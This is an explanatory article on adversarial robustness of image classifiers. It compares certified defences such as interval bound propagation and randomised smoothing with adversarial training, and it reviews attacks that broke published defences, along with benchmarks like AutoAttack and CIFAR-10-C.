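# Certified Robustness and Empirical Defences: When Worst-Case Guarantees Do Better than Training-Time Methods

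## How attacked, guaranteed and shifted accuracy are measured

A model is robust if it keeps giving the right output when its input changes in ways that should not matter. An empirical defence usually changes how the model learns, for instance by training it on deliberately altered images, and researchers then test how robust the model is. A certified defence provides a proof, for individual inputs, that no change within a stated set can alter the model's output. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. They are usually tested on two small sets of pictures, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes).

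Tests and proofs yield different sorts of number, and a careless comparison of the two can favour either side.

### Adversarial examples and the robust loss

Two research groups independently found that a small, calculated change to an input could make a classifier err, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certifiable networks. One group, led by Szegedy, called the altered input an adversarial example. It is a picture that the network misclassifies even though people cannot tell it from a legitimate one. Such changes take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance, so a test with random noise will mostly miss them.

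In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained an ordinary network that classified 99.2% of MNIST test digits correctly. When a simple attack could change every pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), accuracy fell to 6.4%.

Researchers specify what a defence must withstand with a threat model, the set of changes the attacker may make. This set usually contains every change up to a given size, called the perturbation radius and written ε. How size is measured depends on the norm. Under the l-infinity norm, it is the largest change to any single pixel value. Under the l2 norm, it is the straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes. A common choice for CIFAR-10 is an l-infinity radius of 8/255, which lets each colour value, stored as a whole number from 0 to 255, change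 by at most 8. Work on certification generally assumes that the attacker knows the network's architecture and all its weights, as Li, Xie and Li (2020) note in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness.

Ordinary training lowers a model's average loss, a number that grows as the model's scores favour the wrong class. The robust loss is the average loss after the worst change in the threat model:

$$\rho(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

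Here θ is the model's weights, x is a picture, y is its correct label and S is the set of allowed changes. The attacker tries to find the maximum inside the brackets, while the defender tries to choose weights that make the whole expression small. If a model's robust loss were practically zero, no allowed change could make it misclassify a picture.

Nobody knows how to compute that inner maximum efficiently. A typical network consists of ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. As long as no unit's input changes sign, the network is linear and the worst input is easy to find. But n units can have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, and a small change to the picture may change the pattern. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no efficient general method exists unless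 P = NP. Their solver still proved several properties of networks with 300 ReLU units each, designed to run aboard aircraft. Approximating the answer is also hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, for one norm, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of about ln n of the smallest change that fools a network of n neurons, unless P = NP.

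### An estimate from below and a bound from above

Attackers approach the maximum from below. Their standard tool is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which searches for a bad input as follows. It starts from a random point inside the threat model and computes the gradient of the loss, which shows for each pixel whether raising or lowering it would hurt the model more. It moves every pixel a small step α in the harmful direction. If a pixel has now left the allowed range, PGD moves it back to the edge, and then the cycle repeats:

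$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

The symbol Π denotes projection back into the set. The image PGD ends on therefore belongs to the threat model, and its loss cannot exceed the true maximum, though it may be well below it.

Adversarial training runs this search inside the training loop. At each step, PGD attacks the current network, which then trains on the attacked pictures instead of the originals. Mądry and colleagues used 40 PGD steps per picture on MNIST and 7 on CIFAR-10. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of pictures, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They also acknowledged that there might be isolated maxima with much higher loss that PGD doesn't find, so their argument is not a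 proof.

A network's measured robustness depends on the strength of the attack used to test it. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network had a clean accuracy (the share of unaltered test images classified correctly) of 98.8%. With the same weights, its attacked accuracy (the share still classified correctly after the attack) was 95.6% for a one-step attack, 93.2% for PGD with 40 steps, and 89.3% for PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. On CIFAR-10, lengthening the attack from 7 steps to 20 lowered attacked accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%.

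A shared benchmark has since made it less tempting to report results against a weak attack. AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed configuration, and the public leaderboard RobustBench ranks defended models by their accuracy under it. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined 186 adversarially trained models from that leaderboard. The most robust model for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 correctly classified 93.6% of clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack.

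Certified training comes at the same maximum from above. It computes a figure that the loss cannot exceed anywhere in the threat model, and it trains the network to make that figure small. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, write the relation between the approaches as a sandwich:

$$\underline{L}_{\text{adversarial training}}\;\le\;L^{*}_{\text{worst case}}\;\le\;\overline{L}_{\text{certified training}}$$

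The upper bound is loose because it allows for outputs that no picture in the threat model would produce. Training against it pushes the network towards functions that are easy to bound, which often lowers clean accuracy. Partly for this reason, many recent methods train on a blend of the attack and the bound. The blend is not a true upper bound, but Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) report in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of such methods, that training on it works better than training on a true upper bound. The guarantee still holds because a separate program, the verifier, proves it for each test image after training.

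Certified defences commonly use three techniques. Interval bounds track, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values each unit could take as the input ranges over the threat model. Lipschitz bounds limit how fast a network's scores can change as the input moves, so the winning class's lead over the runner-up gives a distance within which the prediction cannot change. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote. The size of the majority gives a radius within which, with a stated high probability, the vote cannot change.

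### From four accuracies to a strict test

Losses are hard to interpret, so researchers report accuracies. They would like to know true robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly both unchanged and under every change in the threat model. Brau and colleagues point out that a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable. A model that confidently misclassifies an image may be provably wrong about every image in its neighbourhood. Certified accuracy therefore counts only inputs that the model classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust.

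For one model, one set of test inputs and one threat model, the four figures fall in a fixed order:

**certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy ≤ clean accuracy**

The first inequality holds because a sound verifier never passes an input that some allowed change could spoil. With randomised smoothing, it holds up to the stated chance of error. The second holds because an attack can only expose failures that exist, and it may miss some. The third holds because the attacker can leave an image unchanged, so an image that the model already gets wrong counts as a success for the attacker.

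Certified accuracy can be far below a network's true robust accuracy. A complete verifier, given enough time, proves either that an input is robust or that a harmful change exists. An incomplete verifier fails to certify some robust inputs because its bounds are too loose. With either kind, a missing proof does not show that the network is fragile. Melis and colleagues report an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 88.67% clean accuracy and, at a radius of 2/255, 72.41% attacked accuracy and roughly zero certified accuracy. The certified figure is so low because the verifier failed on each of the first ten test images within its limit of 1,000 seconds. The network may still be quite robust, and Li and colleagues mention that complete verifiers have certified high robustness in small networks with strong empirical defences.

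Now suppose that someone wants to know whether a certified model A is more robust than an empirically defended model B. Comparing their attacked accuracies will not settle the matter, since the attack may simply have worked less well on one of them. The ordering supplies a stricter test. If A's certified accuracy exceeds B's attacked accuracy, then

$$\text{true}_A\;\ge\;\text{certified}_A\;>\;\text{attacked}_B\;\ge\;\text{true}_B$$

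and A has provably beaten B on those inputs under that threat model. Without such a gap between A's floor and B's ceiling, there is no proof that A is better.

Three hypothetical models are tested on the same 1,000 images at the same radius. Model A has a certified defence. Models B and C were adversarially trained, and the verifier cannot certify either of them on any image.

| Model | Clean | Attacked | Certified | Range for true robust accuracy |
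|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 68% | 64% | 64% to 68% |
| B | 90% | 61% | 0% | 0% to 61% |
| C | 88% | 71% | 0% | 0% to 71% |

A is more robust than B, because at least 640 images are safe with A and at most 610 with B. No future attack can reverse that result. The figures don't settle whether A or C is better. C's true figure might be 70%, which would make it better than A, or 50%, which would make it much worse, and its three-point lead in attacked accuracy is compatible with both. A stronger attack could show that A is better by lowering C's ceiling to, say, 63%, with no new work on A. To show that C is better, someone would have to prove that more than 68% of the images are robust for C.

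A weak attack overestimates B's robust accuracy, so the test can miss cases where the certified model A is more robust, but it can never wrongly favour A. For example, Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network had an accuracy of 95.6% under a one-step attack and 89.3% under the longest attack. A certified model with a guaranteed accuracy of 92% would fail the test against the first figure and pass it against the second.

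Real comparisons are sometimes conclusive and sometimes not. Melis and colleagues trained certified "student" networks with the help of adversarially trained "teachers" of the same design. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the student had certified accuracy of 65.08% and attacked accuracy of 68.39%. The teacher's attacked accuracy was the 72.41% already mentioned, so the ranges overlap and the figures don't show which network is more robust. On MNIST at 0.3, the student's certified accuracy of 93.98% exceeded the teacher's attacked accuracy of 93.83% by 15 images in 10,000, which shows that the student was more robust than that particular teacher. Mao and colleagues measured 95.02% attacked accuracy for a network trained with a newer form of adversarial training, and the student's certified accuracy is too low to show that it is more robust than that network.

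The test also doesn't measure how much clean accuracy a defence loses. The CIFAR-10 student classified 79.21% of clean images correctly, about nine points less than its teacher. Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, so a defended model makes more errors even if it is never attacked. When Bunzel compared defended models with undefended ones of the same or a closely related architecture, the average loss of clean accuracy ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 points, depending on the dataset and threat model.

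### Guarantees from training and from architecture

The teacher and the student on CIFAR-10 have the same seven-layer architecture and differ only in their weights. The verifier could prove almost nothing about the teacher, but it proved the student robust on 65% of test images. The student's guarantee therefore comes from its training. Further training could destroy that guarantee, so a user has to run the verifier again after every update.

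An architectural guarantee follows from how a model or system is built and holds whatever weights it learns. Brau and colleagues describe layers that apply a fixed mathematical function to their unconstrained learned weights before using them. With any weights, the resulting layer never increases the distance between two inputs. A chain of such layers never increases it either, so the network's sensitivity is capped before training starts.

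The cap alone does not make a model robust. The safe distance depends on the difference between the scores of the two leading classes, so training still has to push those scores apart. A capped network trained carelessly gives certificates that are correct but nearly worthless, because the distances they guarantee are tiny. How easily a model can be certified also does not determine how robust it is. A model trained with heavy data augmentation (altered copies of its training pictures) may be hard to fool and impossible to certify, while a simple linear classifier is trivial to certify and may be easy to fool.

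Randomised smoothing is closer to the architectural side. Its theorem applies to any underlying classifier, but one that performs poorly on noisy inputs will produce narrow majorities and small certified radii.

### Corruptions and other shifts

Most problems in ordinary use involve no attacker. Fog or ice on a lens, for example, can produce images unlike those the model was trained on. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use.

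Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, gave researchers a standard way to measure one part of the problem. They wrote programs that imitate 15 types of image damage and applied them to the test images of existing collections. The results include ImageNet-C, made from a large collection of photographs, and CIFAR-10-C. The types fall into four groups:

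- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and changed brightness
- digital: changed contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruption types comes at five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the test set. Corruption accuracy on CIFAR-10-C is usually the plain average over all 75. Four further types (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) are available for tuning a method, because Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 test types, which would make a model look more robust than it is. MNIST has a counterpart, MNIST-C, also with 15 corruptions. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) lists later additions, including a set of ten chosen to look as unlike the original corruptions as possible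 and another that accounts for the scene's three-dimensional layout.

Hendrycks and Dietterich draw the line between shift and attack in terms of averages. With C as a collection of corruptions weighted by how often they occur, and b as a small budget, they compare

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[P(f(c(x))=y)\big]\qquad\text{with}\qquad\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}P(f(x+\delta)=y)$$

Shifted accuracy is an average over corruptions chosen without regard to the classifier. Attacked accuracy is measured under the most harmful small change, which the attacker tailors to the classifier. A shift is the milder problem in this respect, since nobody has searched for the most harmful fog.

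It is harder in another respect, because the change can be very large. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. If every one of them moves by the full 8/255, the l2 distance from the original is 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74, which is the largest that threat model allows. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) points out that common corruptions lie very far from the clean image in such norms. Even brightening a picture uniformly by a tenth of the full scale, which leaves it perfectly legible, moves each pixel more than three times as far as the 8/255 limit allows. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) classes common corruptions as "safe", however large their norm, because they don't change the correct label.

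Enlarging the ball until it includes snow does not work, because the ball would also contain every other change up to that size, including those that erase the object or turn it into something else. No classifier can or should keep its answer for all of them. With an l-infinity radius above 0.5, for example, an attacker can turn any picture uniformly grey. A certificate for a small ball therefore does not show whether a classifier will succeed or fail on snowy pictures, so its accuracy on them has to be measured directly.

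These measurements show that the two kinds of robustness are related but different. Kireev and colleagues trained one network design in three ways and tested it on CIFAR-10-C. Standard training gave 74.6% corruption accuracy. Adversarial training at a radius of 1/255 raised this to 82.7%, even though the corruptions lie far outside that radius. At the usual radius of 8/255, it fell to 73.8%. They attribute the drop to a loss of clean accuracy, which also lowers corruption accuracy. Conversely, attackers had already bypassed adversarial logit pairing when Hendrycks and Dietterich examined it, but a model fine-tuned with this defence still changed its predictions 41% less often over sequences of slightly perturbed images.

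These figures have no equivalent of the strict test. Corruption accuracy is an average over a fixed list of corruptions, so it is neither a lower nor an upper bound. Two models' scores on the same list can be compared directly, but whether the result carries over to corruptions not on the list has to be tested separately.

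## Image-classifier defences broken by later attacks

The usual argument for certified defences starts from the history of empirical ones. Researchers reported good accuracy under attack for many empirical defences, but other researchers' attacks later lowered those figures, sometimes to zero. Accuracy under a particular attack is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, so this could happen to any defence without a proof. The strength of the argument depends on how often it did happen, and to which defences.

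### Hidden gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined the nine papers at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the network but offered no proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence leaves the harmful inputs in place but disrupts the gradient that PGD follows to find them. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, within the threat model each paper had chosen.

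Thermometer encoding, one such defence, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. A tiny change in brightness usually flips none of these digits, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives PGD no useful direction. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's predictions, but replaced it with a smooth ramp to compute the gradient. Each step was slightly wrong, but over many steps the attack succeeded. On CIFAR-10, at a radius almost exactly equal to 8/255, accuracy fell from the published 50% to 0%.

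The same method, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), worked on PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean up each picture before classifying it. PixelDefend's designers had dismissed an attack through the whole system because the gradients were too hard to compute. The attackers computed the gradient as if the clean-up step returned its input unchanged.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of hidden gradients. One is that an attack still fails on some pictures even when it is allowed to replace them entirely. Researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence's robustness was real. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that the five signs do not cover every case, particularly among defences that inject noise into the network.

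### Why randomness at test time did not help

Several of the broken defences added randomness to classification. Stochastic activation pruning randomly sets some of the network's units to zero each time it classifies a picture. This is dropout applied at test time, except that units with large values are more likely to be kept. Another defence randomly resized each picture, then padded its edges by random amounts. An attacker may know everything about such a system except the outcome of the next random draw.

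An ordinary PGD step against it uses the gradient for one draw. The next step meets a different draw, for which the previous move may have been useless, and the attack wanders. The remedy is to average. If r stands for the random draw and f_r for the classifier it produces, then

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x),y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla_x L(f_r(x),y)\big]\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L(f_{r_i}(x),y)$$

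In expectation over transformation, the attacker independently samples the defence's randomness n times at every step and follows the mean gradient. Averaging preserves what the sampled gradients have in common, while the noise specific to each one tends to cancel. The typical size of that noise shrinks with the square root of n, so ten samples reduce it to about a third. This defeats the defence because a random classifier is judged by its average performance, and following the mean gradient directly increases the average loss.

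Averaging gradients over ten random draws per step was enough to reduce the accuracy of stochastic activation pruning on CIFAR-10 to 0%. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. The resizing defence's designers found that their best attack left the network right on 32.8% of the photographs it had originally classified correctly, and they called an attack over many more random patterns "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced that 32.8% to 0.0% by averaging gradients, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

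Randomised smoothing also classifies noisy copies, but this objection does not apply to it. Its certificate concerns the majority vote over the noise, which is already an average, so averaging does not help an attacker defeat the certificate.

### Thirteen defences that had tried to attack themselves

By 2020, nearly every paper proposing a defence tested it against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of that defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether these tests were enough to show that a defence worked. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences for the variety of their ideas, not because they were easy to break, and reported all thirteen results. They circumvented every defence. Some kept part of their accuracy under attack, but most were no more robust than a baseline model without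 the defence.

The original evaluations often made simple mistakes. One defence combined several networks and encouraged them to differ, and it kept 48% accuracy under the attack in its own paper. Tripling that attack's step size lowered accuracy to 26%. Running it for 250 steps lowered accuracy to 10%, repeating it three times lowered it to 7%, and switching to a different kind of attack eventually lowered it to 0%.

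ME-Net, a harder case, discards a large share of a picture's pixels at random and reconstructs the picture from the rest. Its designers had restarted their attack many times, but each step still used only one random mask. Tramèr and colleagues averaged over 40 masks per step, and accuracy under attack fell from 35% to 15%. For a version that added adversarial training, it fell from 50% to 32%, although the same architecture with adversarial training alone scored over 40%. This was probably because the weak attack used during training had taught the network to resist only weak attacks. Training on masked pictures did make the classifier somewhat robust, since Tramèr and colleagues could not push its accuracy below 10% when they removed the pixel-dropping step and attacked it directly.

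Tramèr and colleagues expected one defence to survive. It used a set of adversarially trained detectors, and its designers had tested it with a sensible, purpose-built attack. However, that attack was designed to fool all the detectors, when fooling one was enough. Correcting this reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in another. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no fixed procedure can replace an attack designed by hand for the specific defence.

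### AutoAttack and the re-evaluation of published defences

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) built an attack that needs no tuning. They had traced many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and its loss function. The usual loss, cross-entropy, flattens out when a network is very confident, and the computer may then round its gradient to zero. Multiplying all the network's scores by a large number can cause this without making the network any more robust.

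AutoAttack contains two versions of PGD that begin with large steps and halve them whenever progress stalls. One uses cross-entropy. The other uses a new loss that such rescaling cannot affect:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{\max_{k\neq y}s_k-s_y}{s_{(1)}-s_{(3)}}$$

The numerator of the fraction is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class y, and the denominator is the highest score overall minus the third-highest. Multiplying every score by 1,000 scales both equally, so the fraction stays the same. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without using gradients. The defence fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds.

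Using a variety of attacks matters because one can succeed where another fails. On one CIFAR-10 network, the cross-entropy version left accuracy at 89.48%, while the version with the new loss cut it to 0.00%. On another, FAB had no effect, and Square Attack alone cut accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. Accuracy was lower than the original paper reported for 48 of them, and the other differed by 0.03 points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on randomised defences, averaging gradients over 20 draws. Accuracy was lower than reported in all nine, and by more than 10 points in seven.

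The table gives CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 or practically the same radius.

| Defence | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Accuracy under the later attack | Later attack by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| ME-Net | 35% | 15% | Tramèr and colleagues |
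| Mixup inference (blends the picture with random others) | about 57% | 43.9% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Feature-scattering adversarial training | 60.6% | 36.64% | Croce and Hein |
| Mądry's adversarial training | 47.04% | 44.04% | Croce and Hein |

Mixup inference looks better here than it was. The network it protected, which had a form of adversarial training, already scored 42.5% without it.

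### Adversarial training lost points and survived

The last row of the table is the main evidence against a general distrust of empirical defences. Two of the nine defences from 2018 did not rely on hidden gradients, and both were forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy that either paper claimed. In 2020, AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of Mądry's network by three points. An April 2026 copy of the RobustBench leaderboard still lists 44.04% as the lowest accuracy anyone has obtained on that network.

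Defences described as adversarial training can also lose robustness under later attacks, as feature scattering did when it lost 24 points. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of the evaluation literature, reports that even TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some training settings. It also mentions an attack that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models, so current robustness figures may still fall.

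Meanwhile the method has improved a great deal. A large network published by Bartoldson and colleagues in 2024 currently leads on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% attacked accuracy. They trained it with 300 million additional synthetic images. MeanSparse, which is the same network with an extra operation inserted after training, would lead by AutoAttack alone, with 93.6% and 75.28%, and Bunzel ranks it first in VanillaBench on that basis. But when evaluators used BPDA to adapt the attack to that operation, its attacked accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without it. RobustBench records the same reversal on CIFAR-100, a similar set of pictures in a hundred classes, from 44.78% to 42.25%.

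A fixed attack has to be supplemented with adaptive ones, as Tramèr and colleagues argued. The *RobustBench* leaderboard invites outside evaluations with adaptive attacks, to discourage designers from fitting their defences to AutoAttack.

No newer model seems to have taken the lead. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the Bartoldson network first, and Bunzel noted in July that the newest entry on the leaderboard dated from 2024.

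Robust models are still considerably less accurate on clean images. The best undefended CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's comparison classifies 99.5% of clean images correctly, against 93.6% for MeanSparse. On CIFAR-100, the most robust model under AutoAttack has 75.13% clean accuracy, against 96.08% for the best undefended model. On ImageNet, at the smaller radius of 4/255, the figures are 78.80% and 91.0%. Differences in architecture account for part of these gaps. Where Bunzel could find an undefended model with exactly the same architecture, the robust model's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 7.9 points lower on average.

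### Attacks of a kind the defender did not expect

All these figures are for attackers who keep to the threat model used in training. A real attacker might instead shift the colours or bend the picture slightly. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. The attacks included changes bounded by the usual norms, colour changes, spatial and elastic distortions, and changes resembling JPEG compression.

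Some attacks are harder than others for any model, so Dai and colleagues compare each model with the best accuracy achievable against the attack in question. They estimate this by adversarial training. For a model h and a set K of attacks, the worst-case score is

$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{worst}}(h)=100\times\min_{P\in K}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^{*}(P)}$$

where acc(h, P) is the model's accuracy under attack P and acc\*(P) is the best achievable. A score of 100 would mean that the model matched the specialist on every attack.

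The models did reasonably well on average, but every one of them did worse than random guessing under the worst attack. This is partly because the test takes the minimum over 180 combinations, which picks out the strongest settings. Even so, the result seriously limits what can be concluded from the 73.71% figure. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) likewise describes adversarial training as still unbroken within its threat model, but as failing to carry over to others.

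A certificate also covers only the kinds of change it was proved for. Suppose a verifier proves an image safe against l-infinity changes of up to 8/255. The largest l2 ball inside that set has a radius of only 8/255, or about 0.03, whereas the usual l2 test on CIFAR-10 allows 0.5. The proof does not cover l2 changes that leave the set, or rotations. Unexpected attack types are therefore a reason to doubt both certified and empirical defences.

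### Whether only proofs deserve trust

The accuracy under attack that a defence's own designers report is weak evidence of its robustness. Bilateral adversarial training originally reported 58.6% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about 26 points above a certified model that RobustBench lists with 32.24% certified and 32.64% attacked accuracy. AutoAttack later reduced the 58.6% to 29.35%, which is below the certified model's 32.24%, a figure that never needed correcting.

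Certified training produced the most robust network in one of Croce and Hein's comparisons, which covered nine MNIST models at a radius of 0.3. That network had 93.96% accuracy under attack and a proved minimum of 93.32%. None of the other eight exceeded 92.83% under attack, so its proved minimum was higher than the attacked accuracy of every other model. Mao and colleagues have since measured 95.02% attacked accuracy for a newer adversarially trained network, so it is no longer clear that the certified network is the most robust.

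Most of the broken defences obstructed the attacker's search. Plain adversarial training changes the classifier itself, and years of attacks have lowered its measured robust accuracy by only a few percentage points. Grouping both as "unproved" ignores this difference, and the record does not support the conclusion that a defence without a proof is probably not robust.

A new attack would have to remove more than 41 points from the Bartoldson network's 73.71% robust accuracy to make it less robust than the certified CIFAR-10 model. The largest correction that Croce and Hein found for any CIFAR-10 model at this radius was 40 points, for a defence that had been poorly tested originally. Nobody has proved that a 41-point attack is impossible, but that would be an odd reason to choose the certified model, which misclassifies 55% of unperturbed images.

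In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) deliberately mislabelled 1% of the training pictures, choosing ones that a model was likely to confuse. They then checked whether a small change to these pictures could make the trained network return to the correct label. With Mądry's adversarial training, this worked for 91.1% of the mislabelled pictures whose wrong label the network had learned, while an ordinary attack succeeded on only 36.8% of normal pictures. Some mislabelled pictures also changed class under randomised smoothing and in a network trained with interval bounds, but never within a certified radius.

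The contrast is less damaging to adversarial training because the planted labels were false, so the "failure" was the network returning to the correct label, and because the pictures were chosen for being near a decision boundary. The certified defences' certificates held in the audit, but they were smaller where the network was uncertain. Under randomised smoothing, the average certified radius was 0.449 for normal pictures and 0.061 for planted ones.

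A guarantee can also fail in practice when the mathematics is sound but the program that implements it has errors. Talluri cites a benchmark that exposed bugs in three established verifiers, and Jung and Szyller point to earlier work in which rounding errors let an attacker violate a supposed guarantee. Other attacks use changes that a correct proof does not cover. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes one such attack on certified defences, the Shadow Attack, which makes changes that people hardly notice but that are too large for the certified set.

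## Interval bound training against adversarial training

The leading adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 300 million extra training images, so its 41-point lead over a certified model does not show the effect of the defence alone. A fairer comparison would use the same network design for both adversarial and certified training. Most such comparisons use interval bound propagation (IBP), because the leading certified training methods for l-infinity attacks rely on it.

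### Passing intervals through a network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces each input and activation in a network with a range. A pixel of value x, which an attacker may change by up to ε, becomes the range from x − ε to x + ε. Each layer then turns the ranges of its inputs into ranges for its outputs.

A typical layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b. If c holds the midpoints of the input intervals and r their half-widths, the output intervals have midpoints and half-widths

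$$c'=Wc+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r$$

where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. The midpoints go through the layer like an ordinary picture. The half-widths only ever add up, even where the layer subtracts one input from another. ReLU is easier to handle. Its output never falls as its input grows, so an interval [l, u] becomes [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)].

The last layer gives each class a score. A prediction is safe if the correct class keeps the highest score under every allowed change to the input. To check this, IBP builds the subtraction of each other class's score from the correct class's score into the last weight matrix, then computes a lower bound on each difference. If all these bounds are positive, no allowed change can alter the prediction. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) estimate that IBP takes roughly as much computation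 as two ordinary passes through the network.

Mao and colleagues give the example y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where both inputs can lie anywhere in [−1, 1]:

1. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies in [−2, 2].
2. ReLU turns this into [0, 2].
3. Subtracting from 2 gives [0, 2] again.

This proves that y is never negative. The interval is also exact, since y is 0 when both inputs are 1, and y is 2 when both are −1.

Interval arithmetic can give very loose bounds. For example, x − x is always 0, but with x in [−1, 1] interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1] − [−1, 1] = [−2, 2], because it tracks only the range of each term and not the fact that both are the same x. The same error occurs throughout a real network, because the units in a layer all depend on the same pixels and the next layer adds and subtracts them. The error can grow exponentially with depth. De Palma and colleagues found that, before any training, the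 interval loss was more than ten billion times larger in an 18-layer network than in networks of five or seven layers.

To train with IBP, one puts the lower bounds on the leads into the usual loss. If mᵢ is the bound on the correct class's lead over class i, then

$$L_{\text{IBP}}=\ln\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq y}e^{-m_i}\Big)$$

The loss computed by interval bound propagation (IBP) is a true upper bound on the worst loss in the threat model. Training usually starts with a radius of zero and raises it gradually, because starting at the full radius would make the intervals too wide to be useful. Training can lower the IBP loss only by finding weights that keep the intervals narrow, which rules out many accurate classifiers. Mao and colleagues' seven-layer network classifies 91.27% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly after ordinary training and 67.49% after pure IBP training at a radius of 2/255.

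### Mixing attacks with intervals

Newer methods relax interval training by combining it with an attack. SABR runs PGD to find an adversarial image, then propagates intervals only for a small box around that image, with radius λε for some λ below 1. The small box probably contains inputs nearly as bad as the worst one, and its intervals stay much narrower. TAPS passes intervals through the early layers of the network and runs PGD on the later ones, searching within the box of intermediate values those early layers produce. The interval part overestimates the loss and the attack underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel.

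MTL-IBP simply adds the two losses with a weight τ:

$$L_{\text{MTL-IBP}}=(1-\tau)\,L_{\text{PGD}}+\tau\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

AD-CERT, the teacher-and-student method of Melis and colleagues, keeps the interval term but replaces the attack loss. PGD attacks the student, and the student has to give the attacked picture the same class probabilities that an adversarially trained teacher gives the clean one:

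$$L_{\text{AD-CERT}}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\big\|\,P_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{adv}})\big)+\alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the student's and teacher's probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. With ordinary labels, the loss keeps falling as the correct class's lead grows, but a teacher sets a finite target for that lead. If the teacher gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 5%, the ideal difference between the student's two scores is ln(90/5), or about 2.9. Melis and colleagues suggest that this finite target makes the loss smoother and so easier to combine with intervals.

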